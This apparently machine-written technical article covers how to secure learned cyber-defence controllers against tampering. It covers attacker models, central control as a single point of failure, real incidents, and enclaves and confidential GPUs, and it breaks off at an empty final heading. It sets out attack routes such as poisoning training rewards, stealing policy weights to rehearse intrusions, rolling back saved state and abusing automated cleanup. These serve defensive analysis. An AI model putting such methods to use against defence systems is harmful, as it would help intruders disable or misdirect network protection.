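# Protecting learned controllers in automated cyber defence: enclaves, attestation and runtime integrity

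## What an automated defence controller does and which parts need protecting

Automated cyber defence is the use of software to respond to attacks on a computer network without waiting for a person to approve each step. The software might cut off an infected machine, block traffic or restore a damaged system. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for systems that make decisions, and excludes intrusion detection because detectors only raise alerts. Network operators have traditionally responded by hand or with rules that engineers wrote in advance. A learned controller replaces those rules with a trained model. The term covers both the model and the software around it that turns security observations into defensive commands. The policy is the central part of the controller, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Training stores this rule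 in the model's weights, which are long arrays of numbers, and an engineer cannot tell how the model will behave by reading them.

The case for automating the response rests on speed. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) describes attackers who chain reconnaissance, break-in, movement between machines and data theft within minutes, faster than human analysts can follow. Attackers may also need fewer skilled people than before. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of hacking task, in human-expert time, that a model completes alone in 80% of attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with a November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above even the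 faster trend. A newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. These figures measure how much a model can do unaided, not how fast it works, and AISI gave the model initial access to test networks that had no defenders. The results suggest that there will be more attacks with less human effort behind each, but they don't show how such attacks would fare against a defended network.

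### One decision cycle

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran learned controllers on 37 virtual machines in a cyber range. The range is an isolated network of real operating systems that the Swedish Defence Research Agency maintains for exercises. For two hours, simulated office workers sent mail and opened files while an automated attacker tried to take over machines.

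The cycle begins with sensors, which are small monitoring programs that run on nearly every machine as part of a security product called Wazuh. They compare log entries with a rule set and send the matches to a central server. Every 30 seconds, the controller's software fetches new events from that server and translates them into facts in a database. For example, the facts might record that somebody has tried to exploit a vulnerability on the host "files", and that "files" rates 4 out of 5 for how much the organisation needs it running. The facts available at each 30-second step are the observation. The translation keeps only events that match one of 11 kinds of attack step, so other events never reach the policy.

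Next, a neural network turns the database into a probability for each possible action, and the software takes the most probable one. It can power off a machine, block the machine's traffic to other subnets (separate sections of the network), or wait. The software sends the choice to the Wazuh server, which passes it to an executor, the program on a host, switch or firewall that carries out the command. Finally, the software records the command in the database, and the cycle starts again 30 seconds later. The software does not run the policy when nothing in the database has changed, so an attacker who keeps the sensors from reporting anything new also prevents the policy from running.

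Most research uses a far more abstract setting. The best known is CAGE 2, the second contest in a series called the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, describe its simulated company network of 13 hosts in three subnets. Five are user machines, where the attacker starts. The enterprise subnet holds three hosts and the defender's own machine, and the remaining four hosts form the operational subnet, which contains the attacker's target. Firewalls force the attacker to cross the subnets in that order. At each step the policy receives 52 bits, four for every host, which encode the host's state and signs of the attacker. It then picks one of six kinds of action:

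- sleep, which does nothing;
- monitor, which collects alerts;
- analyse, which examines one host for malware;
- remove, which kills malicious processes on a host;
- restore, which returns a host to a known good state at the price of an outage;
- decoy, which sets up a fake service to attract the attacker.

Combined with the possible targets and variants, these make 145 distinct actions.

In CAGE 2, the attacker and defender move in a fixed order, unlike in a real attack. Bates and colleagues show that this simplification can hide a compromise. If the attacker seizes a host and the defender clears it within the same step, the observation at the end of the step contains no trace of it. They propose counting compromised hosts mid-step as well as at the end, and scoring the defender on the larger number.

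What happens after a command can also feed training. In reinforcement learning, the usual method, a model plays through many simulated attacks and receives a numerical reward after each step. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, give a typical scheme: −2 when the attacker compromises a host, −1 for restoring one, +0.1 for leaving the network alone. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

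G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Whoever chooses the rewards thus decides what the policy treats as a good defence.

A trained policy needs no rewards and can run with its weights frozen, in which case an attacker who wants to corrupt its training has to do so before delivery. Du and Kiekintveld instead trained their policy on the network it was defending, eight virtual machines that it polled every 5 seconds, because simulators leave out login delays, failed commands and the habits of real users. A policy trained this way also learns from the attacker's behaviour, so an attacker can try to corrupt its training while it is defending the network.

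### Kinds of controller

The policies described so far are small networks that take in structured data and return an action almost at once. Language-model agents work with text instead. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) connected general-purpose chat models to CAGE 4, a later and larger contest in the same series. Their adapter rewrote each observation as text, sent it to the model with fixed instructions, and extracted an action and a stated reason from the reply. If the adapter could not parse the reply, the agent took no action for that step.

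A team of GPT-4o-mini agents averaged −2,547 points against a range of attackers, while a team of reinforcement-learning agents averaged −493. The best possible score is zero. The language-model team also took about 104 times as long to run, and some of its agents misidentified which agent had sent a warning. The difference in score is weak evidence about the language models of late 2026, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, each setting ran for only two episodes, and the prompts deliberately withheld the scoring rules. Language models are probably still slower, since they are much larger and generate text for every decision.

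The two designs pose different protection problems. An operator can keep a reinforcement-learning policy as one file on one machine. A language-model agent adds a prompt and a parser, and it often runs on a provider's computers, as did several of the models Castro and colleagues tested. It may also read log text that an attacker partly wrote.

Controllers also differ in how much of the network each one defends. CAGE 2 has a single central policy for all 13 hosts. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) describes the five policies in CAGE 4: four defend one subnet of 16 hosts each, and the fifth defends three such subnets. Each policy receives data only from its own segment and may broadcast one byte per step to the others. Castro and colleagues used five bits of that byte to identify the segments where trouble seemed to originate,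 two for its severity and one to signal that the sender was busy. A per-host design would put a small policy on every machine. A central controller can relate events across the whole network, but if its policy is corrupted, it misdirects the defence of every host. Dividing the work limits how many hosts one corrupted policy can affect, but it creates more policies to protect and more messages that an intruder could forge.

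A conventional policy has a fixed set of inputs for each host, so adding a machine to the network means retraining the model. Operators have to replace the weights whenever the network changes, and each replacement gives an attacker another chance to slip in a different file. Dudman and Bull avoid this retraining with a model architecture that accepts graphs of any size, as do Nyberg and colleagues.

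### How far the field has come

The evidence that learned controllers work comes mostly from simulators, and much of it is weak. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, seven of them on network defence. They found an average of 5.8 methodological pitfalls per paper and at least two in every paper. Policies also perform worse outside the simulator. Du and Kiekintveld cite a success rate of 66% for early policies transferred from the simulator behind the CAGE contests to a matching network of virtual machines. Hicks and colleagues mention a British defence programme that transferred a policy from a simulator to virtual machines and physical hardware, with some success and a great deal of engineering.

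The Swedish range gives the most informative comparison, because people did the same job under the same attack. The table shows the average total harm in a two-hour episode with simulated users present. This includes harm from compromised machines and from the defender's own shutdowns and blocks, so lower is better. The "exploratory" attacker roamed the network, and the "guided" one headed for a particular machine.

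| Defender | Exploratory attacker | Guided attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |
| Learned policy, trained with false alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Learned policy, trained without false alerts | 14,270 | 13,205 |
| No defence | 10,875 | 2,883 |

Only five people took part, so the human figures are rough, but the best learned policy's penalty was about twice the operators' in one case and three times theirs in the other. Against the guided attacker, doing nothing incurred a lower penalty than any automated defence. Nyberg and colleagues explain that their scoring penalises shutdowns and blocks heavily, while this attacker took over few valuable machines, so a defender had to act precisely to do better than doing nothing. Doing nothing also had the lowest penalty in the episodes without simulated users. The users widened the gap because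 their ordinary work set off false alerts, which the controllers acted on. The policy trained with false alerts waited more often and did much better as a result. Nyberg and colleagues consider the approach promising but far from practical use.

Du and Kiekintveld report that, after three days of training, their controller's losses were roughly half those of two standard learning methods, against attackers that followed two fixed scripts. An earlier joint study by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had called the field's capabilities rudimentary compared with real networks. The newer range results narrow that gap but do not close it.

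Very little of this work considers attacks on the controller itself. Du and Kiekintveld exclude model theft, policy poisoning and deceptive inputs from their scope, and Nyberg and colleagues say only that automated agents may open new routes for attackers. Knowledge about protecting such controllers therefore comes mostly from related systems, such as industrial controllers and software-defined networks, and applying it to learned defence requires some inference.

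### The parts to protect

Drawing on interviews with government and outside experts, CSET and the Turing Institute require defence agents to be secure against leaks, theft and compromise. In a learned controller, this requirement applies to seven parts.

- Observations are the alerts, logs and network data on their way from the sensors to the policy, together with the rules that translate them.
- Weights hold the policy. A person who copies them can rehearse an attack in private until it works, and a person who alters them alters the defence.
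- Decision code loads the weights, encodes the observation and selects the action. Swapping "most probable" for "least probable" in one line would ruin a sound model.
- Commands and credentials make the executors act. In the Swedish range, anyone with access to the Wazuh server's command interface could power off any monitored machine without touching the policy.
- Saved state is what the controller keeps between steps, such as its record of past alerts and of the machines it has isolated. An attacker who restores an older, genuine copy (a rollback) can make it lose track of an intrusion.
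- Updates bring new weights, code and detection rules, and with them a route into each of those parts.
- Runtime-generated code is executable code that did not exist at start-up, such as a compiled traffic filter or an automatic patch. The controllers above choose from a fixed menu and generate none. One that writes its own filters produces programs that nobody could inspect beforehand.

### Four attackers

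How exposed each part is depends on the attacker's position.

The host attacker controls an ordinary machine on the network, such as an office computer or a web server. They can fake or suppress that machine's alerts and watch how the defence reacts, but they cannot access the machine that runs the controller. In the Swedish range, the attacker's first machine ran no monitoring program, so the controller could not observe it or switch it off.

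The administrator attacker, either an intruder or a dishonest employee, has administrator rights on the computer where the controller runs. On an ordinary machine, those rights let the attacker read the weights from memory, replace the decision code and issue commands in the controller's name.

The physical attacker can open that computer, attach probes to its memory or exchange its parts.

The supply attacker can alter training data or updates before they reach the controller, and may never enter the defended network.

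One person can hold several of these positions, and a capable host attacker will usually try to become an administrator attacker. Researchers studying learned defence concentrate on the host attacker, whom they generally model as attacking the network and ignoring the controller. Hicks and colleagues point to one early exception, a training environment called FARLAND, in which the attacker also manipulates the defender's observations.

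Defences against all four use two cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Both tools establish that a file is the one somebody approved, but not that the file is any good, so a policy that the supply attacker poisoned before approval passes both checks.

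The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. If the guarantee is that executors receive only commands the policy chose, the trusted computing base in an arrangement like the Swedish one includes the program that queries the policy, the operating system and processor it runs on, and the whole Wazuh server. The attacker with administrator access already controls the operating system, so the guarantee fails against them as long as the operating system is in the trusted computing base.

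## Why a central learned controller becomes a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown disables everything that depends on it. In the Swedish range, alerts from nearly every machine reach the policy through one Wazuh server, and every command returns through it. An executor in a design like this can check that a command came from the right server, but not whether the command is sensible, because the alerts that would justify or contradict it are on other machines.

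A controller can fail in three ways. It can stop working (a loss of availability), issue harmful commands (a loss of integrity), or reveal its policy to an attacker (a loss of confidentiality).

### How each failure reaches the defended machines

An attacker can stop the controller by crashing its server, flooding it with events or cutting its links to the executors. The executors then fall back on whatever default their designers chose. If they keep their last commands, machines the controller had isolated stay isolated, and new infections get no response. If they drop those commands after a time limit, compromised machines rejoin the network. An attacker who knows which default applies can plan around it.

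An attacker can use a central controller's commands to make the executors do the damage. The attacker may have altered the policy, the decision code or the observations, or may hold the credentials that the controller uses to send commands. In each case the executor receives a command authenticated as the controller's and carries it out. The attacker no longer has to break into hosts one at a time, so the harm spreads as fast as the server can send messages. The harm can also be slow and hard to notice. In the CAGE 2 simulator, restoring a host causes an outage, so a corrupted policy that restored one healthy host after another would keep part of the network down with commands that look like ordinary defence. A policy that did nothing whenever one particular machine showed signs of attack would be even harder to notice, because a good controller also waits much of the time.

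A leaked policy doesn't change the controller's commands, so the executors keep working normally and the operator sees no symptom. The harm comes later, when an attacker who has studied the policy picks a route through the network that triggers no response. The executors' actions also reveal the policy gradually. When an executor cuts off a machine, the intruder there learns that some recent action probably triggered the response. If a vendor ships the same weights to many customers, a copy stolen from one exposes the rest.

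An operator who suspects that the controller is issuing harmful commands has to switch it off, which leaves the network with no automated defence. ConnectWise, which makes software that IT contractors use to run their clients' systems, made a similar choice in October 2026 when it suspended its Cloud Backup service. Jones (2026), in *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, reports that contractors had blamed compromised credentials for an intrusion into tenants, the separate areas that customers hold in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the campaign to a group it tracks as Storm-0940. In this case the attackers used the AI, an agent system called ARTEX, to speed up their work.

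### Incidents on centrally managed systems

The best-documented recent case of harmful commands comes from device management. Microsoft Intune is a cloud service that lets an administrator configure, lock or erase an organisation's computers and phones. On 11 March 2026, attackers erased a large number of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, apparently through the company's own Intune account. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays what an unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer. The source said the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a Global Administrator account with wider powers, and sent the erase command to almost 80,000 devices within hours. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Cisco's threat researchers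 also thought the attackers had probably used the Intune console.

The attackers, who call themselves Handala, claimed much more, saying they had erased over 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices and stolen 50 terabytes of data. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that threat analysts regard the group as a front for Iran's intelligence ministry. Neither device count is well supported. The group had an obvious reason to exaggerate, the lower figure rests on one anonymous source, and Stryker gave no count in its later filings with the US securities regulator. TechRadar reports that investigators found no evidence of stolen data.

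Stryker at first ruled out malware, but its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on 23 March, describes a malicious file that ran commands and hid the attackers' activity. The file could not spread. If the press accounts are right, the attackers did not need it to, because the management service delivered the erase command.

The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed custom-made implants. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), its connected hospital beds and defibrillators were unaffected because they operate independently of the company's network. Its factories took about three weeks to return to full operation. Stryker's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) reports a material effect on first-quarter results, but not on the full-year forecast. Stryker told investors that sales, excluding acquisitions, grew 2.4% in the quarter,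 compared with the 8% to 9.5% it had expected for 2026 as a whole.

A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) advised anyone who runs such a system to give each administrative role the fewest permissions it needs, use login methods that resist phishing, and require a second administrator to approve drastic actions such as erasing devices. The first two measures apply to a learned controller's credentials with little change. The approval rule is harder to apply, because a controller that waits for a person before every drastic command loses much of the speed that justified automating the response.

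Attackers can also use the channel that delivers updates, and a learned controller's weights would arrive through such a channel. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) describes how an intruder used stolen credentials to enter the update system of cPGuard, a security tool for Linux servers, on 2 November 2026. Versions 5.88.12 to 5.88.19 then carried a script that installed a backdoor and collected password hashes, database settings and command histories. The script sent this data to a licensing server belonging to the tool's maker, OPSSHIELD, where the intruder retrieved 32 files, each from a different customer's server. OPSSHIELD detected the attack within 12 hours. It has not disclosed how many servers installed the bad versions, so the 32 files give only a minimum for the number affected. Some servers may have escaped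 because they check for updates only at intervals. Version 5.88.25 removes the backdoor, but owners still have to change every password and key that the script may have copied.

Security products on individual machines already respond automatically in a small way, by deleting or repairing suspicious files. *The cleanup code is the attack surface* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter of 8 September, summarises attacks on these automatic responses in products from CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Avast. CrowdStrike's Falcon, for example, strips macros (small embedded programs) out of Office documents. An exploit called FalconFlank abuses that step to make Falcon write a file of the attacker's choice into a Windows system folder, and Windows then runs the file with the highest privileges. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont says the exploits against all three products work. Kaspersky and Avast's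 owner had fixed their flaws by the newsletter's date, but CrowdStrike had not released a patch.

These flaws raise an intruder's privileges on one machine and do not spread by themselves. They matter to a central controller because the intruder could plant a file that looks malicious and wait for the controller to order its removal. Even though the order would be correct, the clean-up would give the intruder control of the machine.

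The largest failure began by accident on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for its Falcon security software that crashed the Windows machines that loaded it. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected about 8.5 million devices. Many crashed again on restarting, so technicians had to repair them by hand. On 29 May 2025, a software fault at its competitor SentinelOne deleted network routes inside SentinelOne's cloud. Customers lost their management console for several hours, but the agents on their machines kept running and could still block threats. A network whose executors only carry out a central controller's commands would lose this protection in a similar outage.

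These cases show that executors will carry out an authentic command or install an authentic update at full scale, whoever is behind it and whether or not anyone meant harm, and that the damage can be done within hours. Nobody has shown that a learned controller was involved in any of them. In the Stryker and cPGuard attacks, the intruders reportedly got in with credentials, and they did not have to outwit any detection model. An organisation that puts a trained policy in charge of the same kind of systems takes on these weaknesses even if nobody attacks the policy itself.

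### What learning adds to an older problem

Network engineers had centralised control before learned defence existed. In a conventional network, each router and switch determines where to send traffic. Software-defined networking moves that work to a controller, a program that installs rules in the switches. *Software-Defined Networking* (Kreutz, Ramos and colleagues, 2014) describes how each rule matches certain traffic and specifies whether the switch should forward, drop or alter it. Whoever commands the controller can therefore redirect or block traffic anywhere in the network.

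Securing these controllers took a long time. In *Trailing the Snail*, Scott-Hayward (2017) followed two widely used open-source controllers, OpenDaylight and ONOS, and assessed them against 11 security features she had set out earlier. These include running several controller instances so that a single crash cannot stop the network, isolating the controller's applications from each other, protecting links to the switches, and keeping logs detailed enough for an audit. When a researcher reported a vulnerability in OpenDaylight in August 2014, its developers took until January 2015 to produce a patch. In 2017, ONOS could verify who users were but could not limit what they did, so anyone allowed to view applications could also stop them. An add-on gave applications separate permissions, but nobody used it because it was not part of the standard build.

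One of Scott-Hayward's examples, Defense4All, is close to automated cyber defence. It was the first security application for OpenDaylight, and it detected floods of hostile traffic and redirected them through the controller. Part of its command interface did not check credentials, so an intruder who could reach that interface might have steered the defence without touching its detection logic. Both projects have had years to improve since then, so the findings are better evidence of how such systems develop than of their present state.

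A learned controller has all these problems and some of its own. An engineer can read a rule such as "drop everything from this machine to the payroll server" and compare it with what the organisation intended. A trained policy comes with no such description, so nobody can easily check whether a particular command is what a sound policy would have chosen. Testing every case is impractical even for a small network. The CAGE 2 policy receives 52 bits, which allow 2^52 combinations, or about 4.5 quadrillion. Many of these can never occur, but checking them all at a million per second would take about 143 years, and somebody would still have to know the right answer in each case.

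This makes it hard for operators to tell a corrupted controller from one that performs poorly for other reasons. In the Swedish range, the policy trained without false alerts incurred a higher penalty than no defence at all, and nobody had tampered with it. When a controller shuts down healthy machines, the cause may be an attack, poor training or a change in the network that its training did not cover.

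An attacker who copies the weights can also study the defence in private. The usual mathematical description of a contest between attacker and defender has the network move from state s to a new state s′ with a probability T that depends on both sides' moves. Once the defender's policy π is fixed and known, the attacker can fold it into the description of the network:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_d π(d | o(s)) · T(s′ | s, a, d)

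Here a is the attacker's move, d runs over the defensive commands, and o(s) is the observation the controller receives. The state s includes anything the controller has saved from earlier steps. The sum weights each outcome by the probability that the policy issues the command leading to it. If the controller always takes the most probable action, as the Swedish one does, only one term of the sum remains. The defender is then a predictable part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker can use ordinary reinforcement learning to find a route that the defender handles badly.

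Without the weights, an attacker has to experiment on the live network. A controller that decides every 30 seconds makes at most 2,880 decisions a day, and the attacker may lose a foothold with each failed experiment. A private copy removes both limits. The attacker still needs a good model of the target network to find T, and policies transfer poorly from simulators to real machines, which should hinder attackers as well as defenders. But a stolen policy takes longer to replace than a stolen password. Du and Kiekintveld trained theirs for three days, and a replacement trained in the same way may well have similar weaknesses.

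Retraining gives an attacker another way in. Conventional controllers are also updated, but a reviewer can read the changes to their code, whereas changes to a learned policy appear as a long list of numbers. An attacker can also alter the recorded attacks, simulator or rewards used in training, without touching the finished file. In the reward scheme that Hicks and colleagues give as typical, the defender receives a reward of −1 for restoring a host. If an attacker changed that to +1, training would favour a policy that repeatedly restores healthy hosts. The resulting weights would carry a genuine signature because the operator's own training system made them.

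### Central control or agents on each host

Designers accept these risks because central control has advantages. Kreutz and colleagues argue that a controller with a view of the whole network can make more consistent decisions, and that changing one central program causes fewer errors than configuring each device separately. Decentralised networks have large failures too. In the same survey, Kreutz and colleagues note that one misconfigured router can, in rare cases, disrupt the whole internet for hours.

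A central controller's wide view matters in cyber defence because an intruder who moves through several machines may leave only a faint sign on each, which separate policies like those in CAGE 4 could easily miss. The operator also has only one system to harden, monitor and patch, and can keep it on a machine that nobody uses for email. If an agent runs on an office computer instead, an intruder who gains administrator rights there can switch it off.

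Suppose a network has n hosts and an attacker corrupts any given controller with probability p. With a single central controller, all n hosts are lost with probability p. With a separate agent on each host and independent failures, the expected number of lost hosts is still np, but the probability of losing them all falls to p^n. For 100 hosts and p = 1%, the central design has a 1 in 100 chance of total loss, and the distributed design has practically none. In this model, however, the distributed design loses small numbers of hosts more often.

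A well-protected central controller should have a lower p than an agent on an exposed machine, which favours centralising. The model also assumes that agents fail independently, which is unlikely. If every agent runs the same code and weights, and an attacker finds a flaw common to all of them with probability q, the chance of total loss is at least q however many agents there are. Kreutz and colleagues make a related distinction between logical and physical centralisation. Large software-defined networks spread their controller over several machines for speed and reliability, but it still acts as one controller. The copies protect against a crash, but not against a bad policy that they all share.

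The strongest argument for agents on each host comes from military networks. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture, Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron et al., 2019) describes a NATO research group's design for software that defends the computers on a single vehicle, ship or drone. An enemy may jam the vehicle's radio, or its crew may have to keep radio silence to avoid detection. Sensors then cannot report to a distant centre, and the centre cannot send commands back, so the group considers conventional centralised defence often infeasible. The crew are unlikely to have the skill or time to defend the computers themselves, and a drone has no crew. The agent therefore has to detect malware, plan a response and carry it out on its own.

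Kott and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may delete important data or disable friendly software, and they weigh that risk against the death or destruction that an unanswered attack could cause in war. An ordinary company would probably weigh it differently. Enemy malware will also try to find and destroy the agent, so Kott and colleagues want it to stay hidden.

In the design by Kott and colleagues, an agent may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides, so one corrupted agent can wreck only one computer. An agent that can act without outside orders is also less exposed to forged ones, although Kott and colleagues argue for this autonomy mainly because communication links may be jammed or silent.

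The argument from lost links is weaker for most company networks because their connections usually work, but it becomes stronger during an attack, when the intruder may cut them. The design also keeps some central authority. When communications allow, a remote controller can direct the agents, modify their actions and update their software. Anyone who takes over that controller could send the same harmful update to every agent within reach. A faulty update could also disable them all, much as CrowdStrike's disabled computers in 2024.

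## Running the controller in a secure enclave

An administrator of the machine can read and change the memory of a controller on a central server or an agent on an office computer. Encrypting the weights on disk and the traffic from the sensors does not prevent this, because the controller has to decrypt both before it can use them. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is meant to stop an attacker with administrator access. It is a process or virtual machine that the processor isolates so that the host's operating system should be unable to read or alter it.

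Homomorphic encryption would expose even less than an enclave, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes up to 10,000 times the time and storage of ordinary calculation, which rules it out for language models. Homomorphic encryption also gives no assurance that the computer did the right calculation, so an administrator could still corrupt a command. An enclave works on decrypted data inside the processor and runs at close to normal speed, but its security depends on the hardware.

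### How a process enclave works

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate part of one process and treat all other software on the computer as hostile. To create an enclave, an ordinary program asks the operating system to reserve pages in a protected region of memory and copy in the enclave's code and starting data. *TruSDN* (Paladi and Gehrmann, 2017) describes how the processor hashes the code, data and page layout during loading. When loading ends, the processor fixes the final hash, which is the enclave's measurement. From then on, no outside software can modify the enclave.

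The operating system loads the starting code and data, so an administrator can read them, and they should contain no secrets. The owner sends the weights and keys later, over an encrypted channel. The owner first checks the measurement through remote attestation, a protocol in which the machine supplies signed evidence of what it is running. If an administrator had changed one line of the decision code before loading, the measurement would differ and the owner would withhold the weights.

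The surrounding program enters the enclave by calling one of a fixed set of functions, for example one that processes an encrypted observation. The code inside either returns a result or calls out when it needs something from the operating system, such as a file. Each exit takes time because the processor must save the enclave's state and invalidate its caches.

Two mechanisms keep the administrator out while the enclave runs. The processor checks every attempt to reach the enclave's pages and blocks any that comes from outside, including from the operating system or another enclave. An encryption engine on the processor chip encrypts the pages as they leave for memory and decrypts them when they return, so someone who reads the memory chips directly gets ciphertext.

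SGX originally required programmers to split an application by hand into protected and unprotected parts. Chrapek and colleagues avoided this with Gramine, a small library that runs inside the enclave and handles an application's requests to the operating system. Memory was another obstacle. In *SECURETF*, Quoc, Gregor and colleagues (2021) ran Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow in SGX when applications had only about 94 MB of enclave memory. They also supported TensorFlow Lite, a cut-down version, partly because it needs less memory.

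A small defence policy would have fitted even then. For example, a policy that takes the 52 bits of CAGE 2 as input, passes them through two layers of 256 units and scores 145 actions has about 116,000 weights. At four bytes each, they take up less than half a megabyte. A language model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB at two bytes each, and by 2025 Chrapek and colleagues could run models of that size in SGX on server processors.

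### Confidential virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. The assumed attacker controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a physical computer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's version works. A separate security processor on the chip generates a key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, where the hypervisor cannot read it. The memory controller encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to its private memory. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts its register contents.

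Encryption alone does not stop a hypervisor from changing which memory the virtual machine reads. Suppose the controller keeps its list of isolated machines in an encrypted page. The hypervisor could copy that page, wait until the controller adds a machine, and put the old copy back. The old copy would decrypt correctly, and the controller would lose track of the newly added machine. AMD's two earlier designs for encrypting virtual machines could not detect this.

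SEV-SNP adds a table with one entry for each 4 KB page of physical memory. The entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address at which the page should appear, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The hypervisor cannot write to a page that belongs to a virtual machine, so it cannot overwrite the page with an old copy. If it instead assigns a different page to the same address, the instruction that makes the assignment always clears the "accepted" flag, and the hardware raises a fault the next time the controller reads that address. The virtual machine's software has already accepted a page for that address, so it can detect the substitution and should shut down. As long as it does, a read either returns the last value written or raises a fault.

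A virtual machine is easier to use than SGX because ordinary software runs in it unchanged, but the trusted computing base then includes its whole operating system and background services. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX considerably easier to work with than SGX for complex programs, but the user has to set up protections that Gramine applies automatically, such as encrypting files on disk.

All of these designs also depend on the chip maker. According to Asad and colleagues, an SEV-SNP user has to assume that AMD's chips contain no back door, that its firmware has no exploitable flaw and that it keeps its root keys secret. The user also has to assume that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack the hardware.

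### Confidential GPUs

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's confidential mode extends a virtual machine's protection to them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a server that combines TDX with eight B200 GPUs. Each GPU starts in a confidential state and releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The hardware and drivers then encrypt traffic between the virtual machine and the GPUs, and between one GPU and another. Confidential mode reserves a fixed 700 MB on each GPU, which is small compared with the 183 GB of usable memory.

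The table compares the three arrangements for a learned controller. All of them also require the main processor and its firmware to be sound.

| | SGX enclave | Confidential virtual machine | Virtual machine with confidential GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that must be correct | Controller code and a small support library | Controller code and a full operating system | The same, plus the GPU's driver and firmware |
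| Memory | About 94 MB for applications in 2021; enough for a 7-billion-parameter model on 2025 test servers | Whatever the virtual machine has | Adds 183 GB for each B200 |
| Best suited to | A small policy with a simple decoder | A policy that needs a database or other ordinary software | A large language model |

For a small policy, a reviewer has far less code to examine with SGX. That advantage shrinks if the controller also needs a database and a security product's event-processing software inside the enclave.

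### What the protection costs

Chrapek and colleagues measured the performance of Meta's Llama 2 language model on servers without GPUs. With the 7-billion-parameter version on a single processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8% to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5% to 10.7%. Part of TDX's overhead comes from using a virtual machine, since an unprotected one was 1.8% to 5.4% slower than the bare machine. When they spread the model over two processors, TDX's overhead rose to between 12% and 24%, because the hardware has to encrypt traffic between the processors and the drivers did not keep data close to the processor that used it. A controller that fits on one processor avoids this additional slowdown.

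The figures for GPUs vary much more. Chrapek and colleagues found a loss of 4% to 8% on NVIDIA's H100, and the loss shrank as they gave the GPU more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, and advises operators to measure their own model instead of assuming one figure. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured losses of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, although they note that NVIDIA reports a similarly small loss.

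Asad and Grunseid trace much of the difference to the instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU. Sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because it passes through an encrypted control channel. They then imitated a language model that needs about 181 such instructions for each step of text generation. Confidential mode lengthened the step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds when the software sent the instructions one by one, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds when it recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it as a unit. The arithmetic on the GPU took about the same time in both modes.

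These benchmarks mostly measure servers that answer many requests at once, which spreads the fixed overhead across them. A defence controller often has only one observation to process, so it may slow down proportionally more. Whether the delay matters depends on the decision cycle. If a language model normally takes 5 seconds to choose a command, a 40% loss of throughput lengthens that to about 8.3 seconds. This still fits the 30-second cycle of the Swedish range, but not the 5-second polling that Du and Kiekintveld used.

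### A controller in an enclave, 2021

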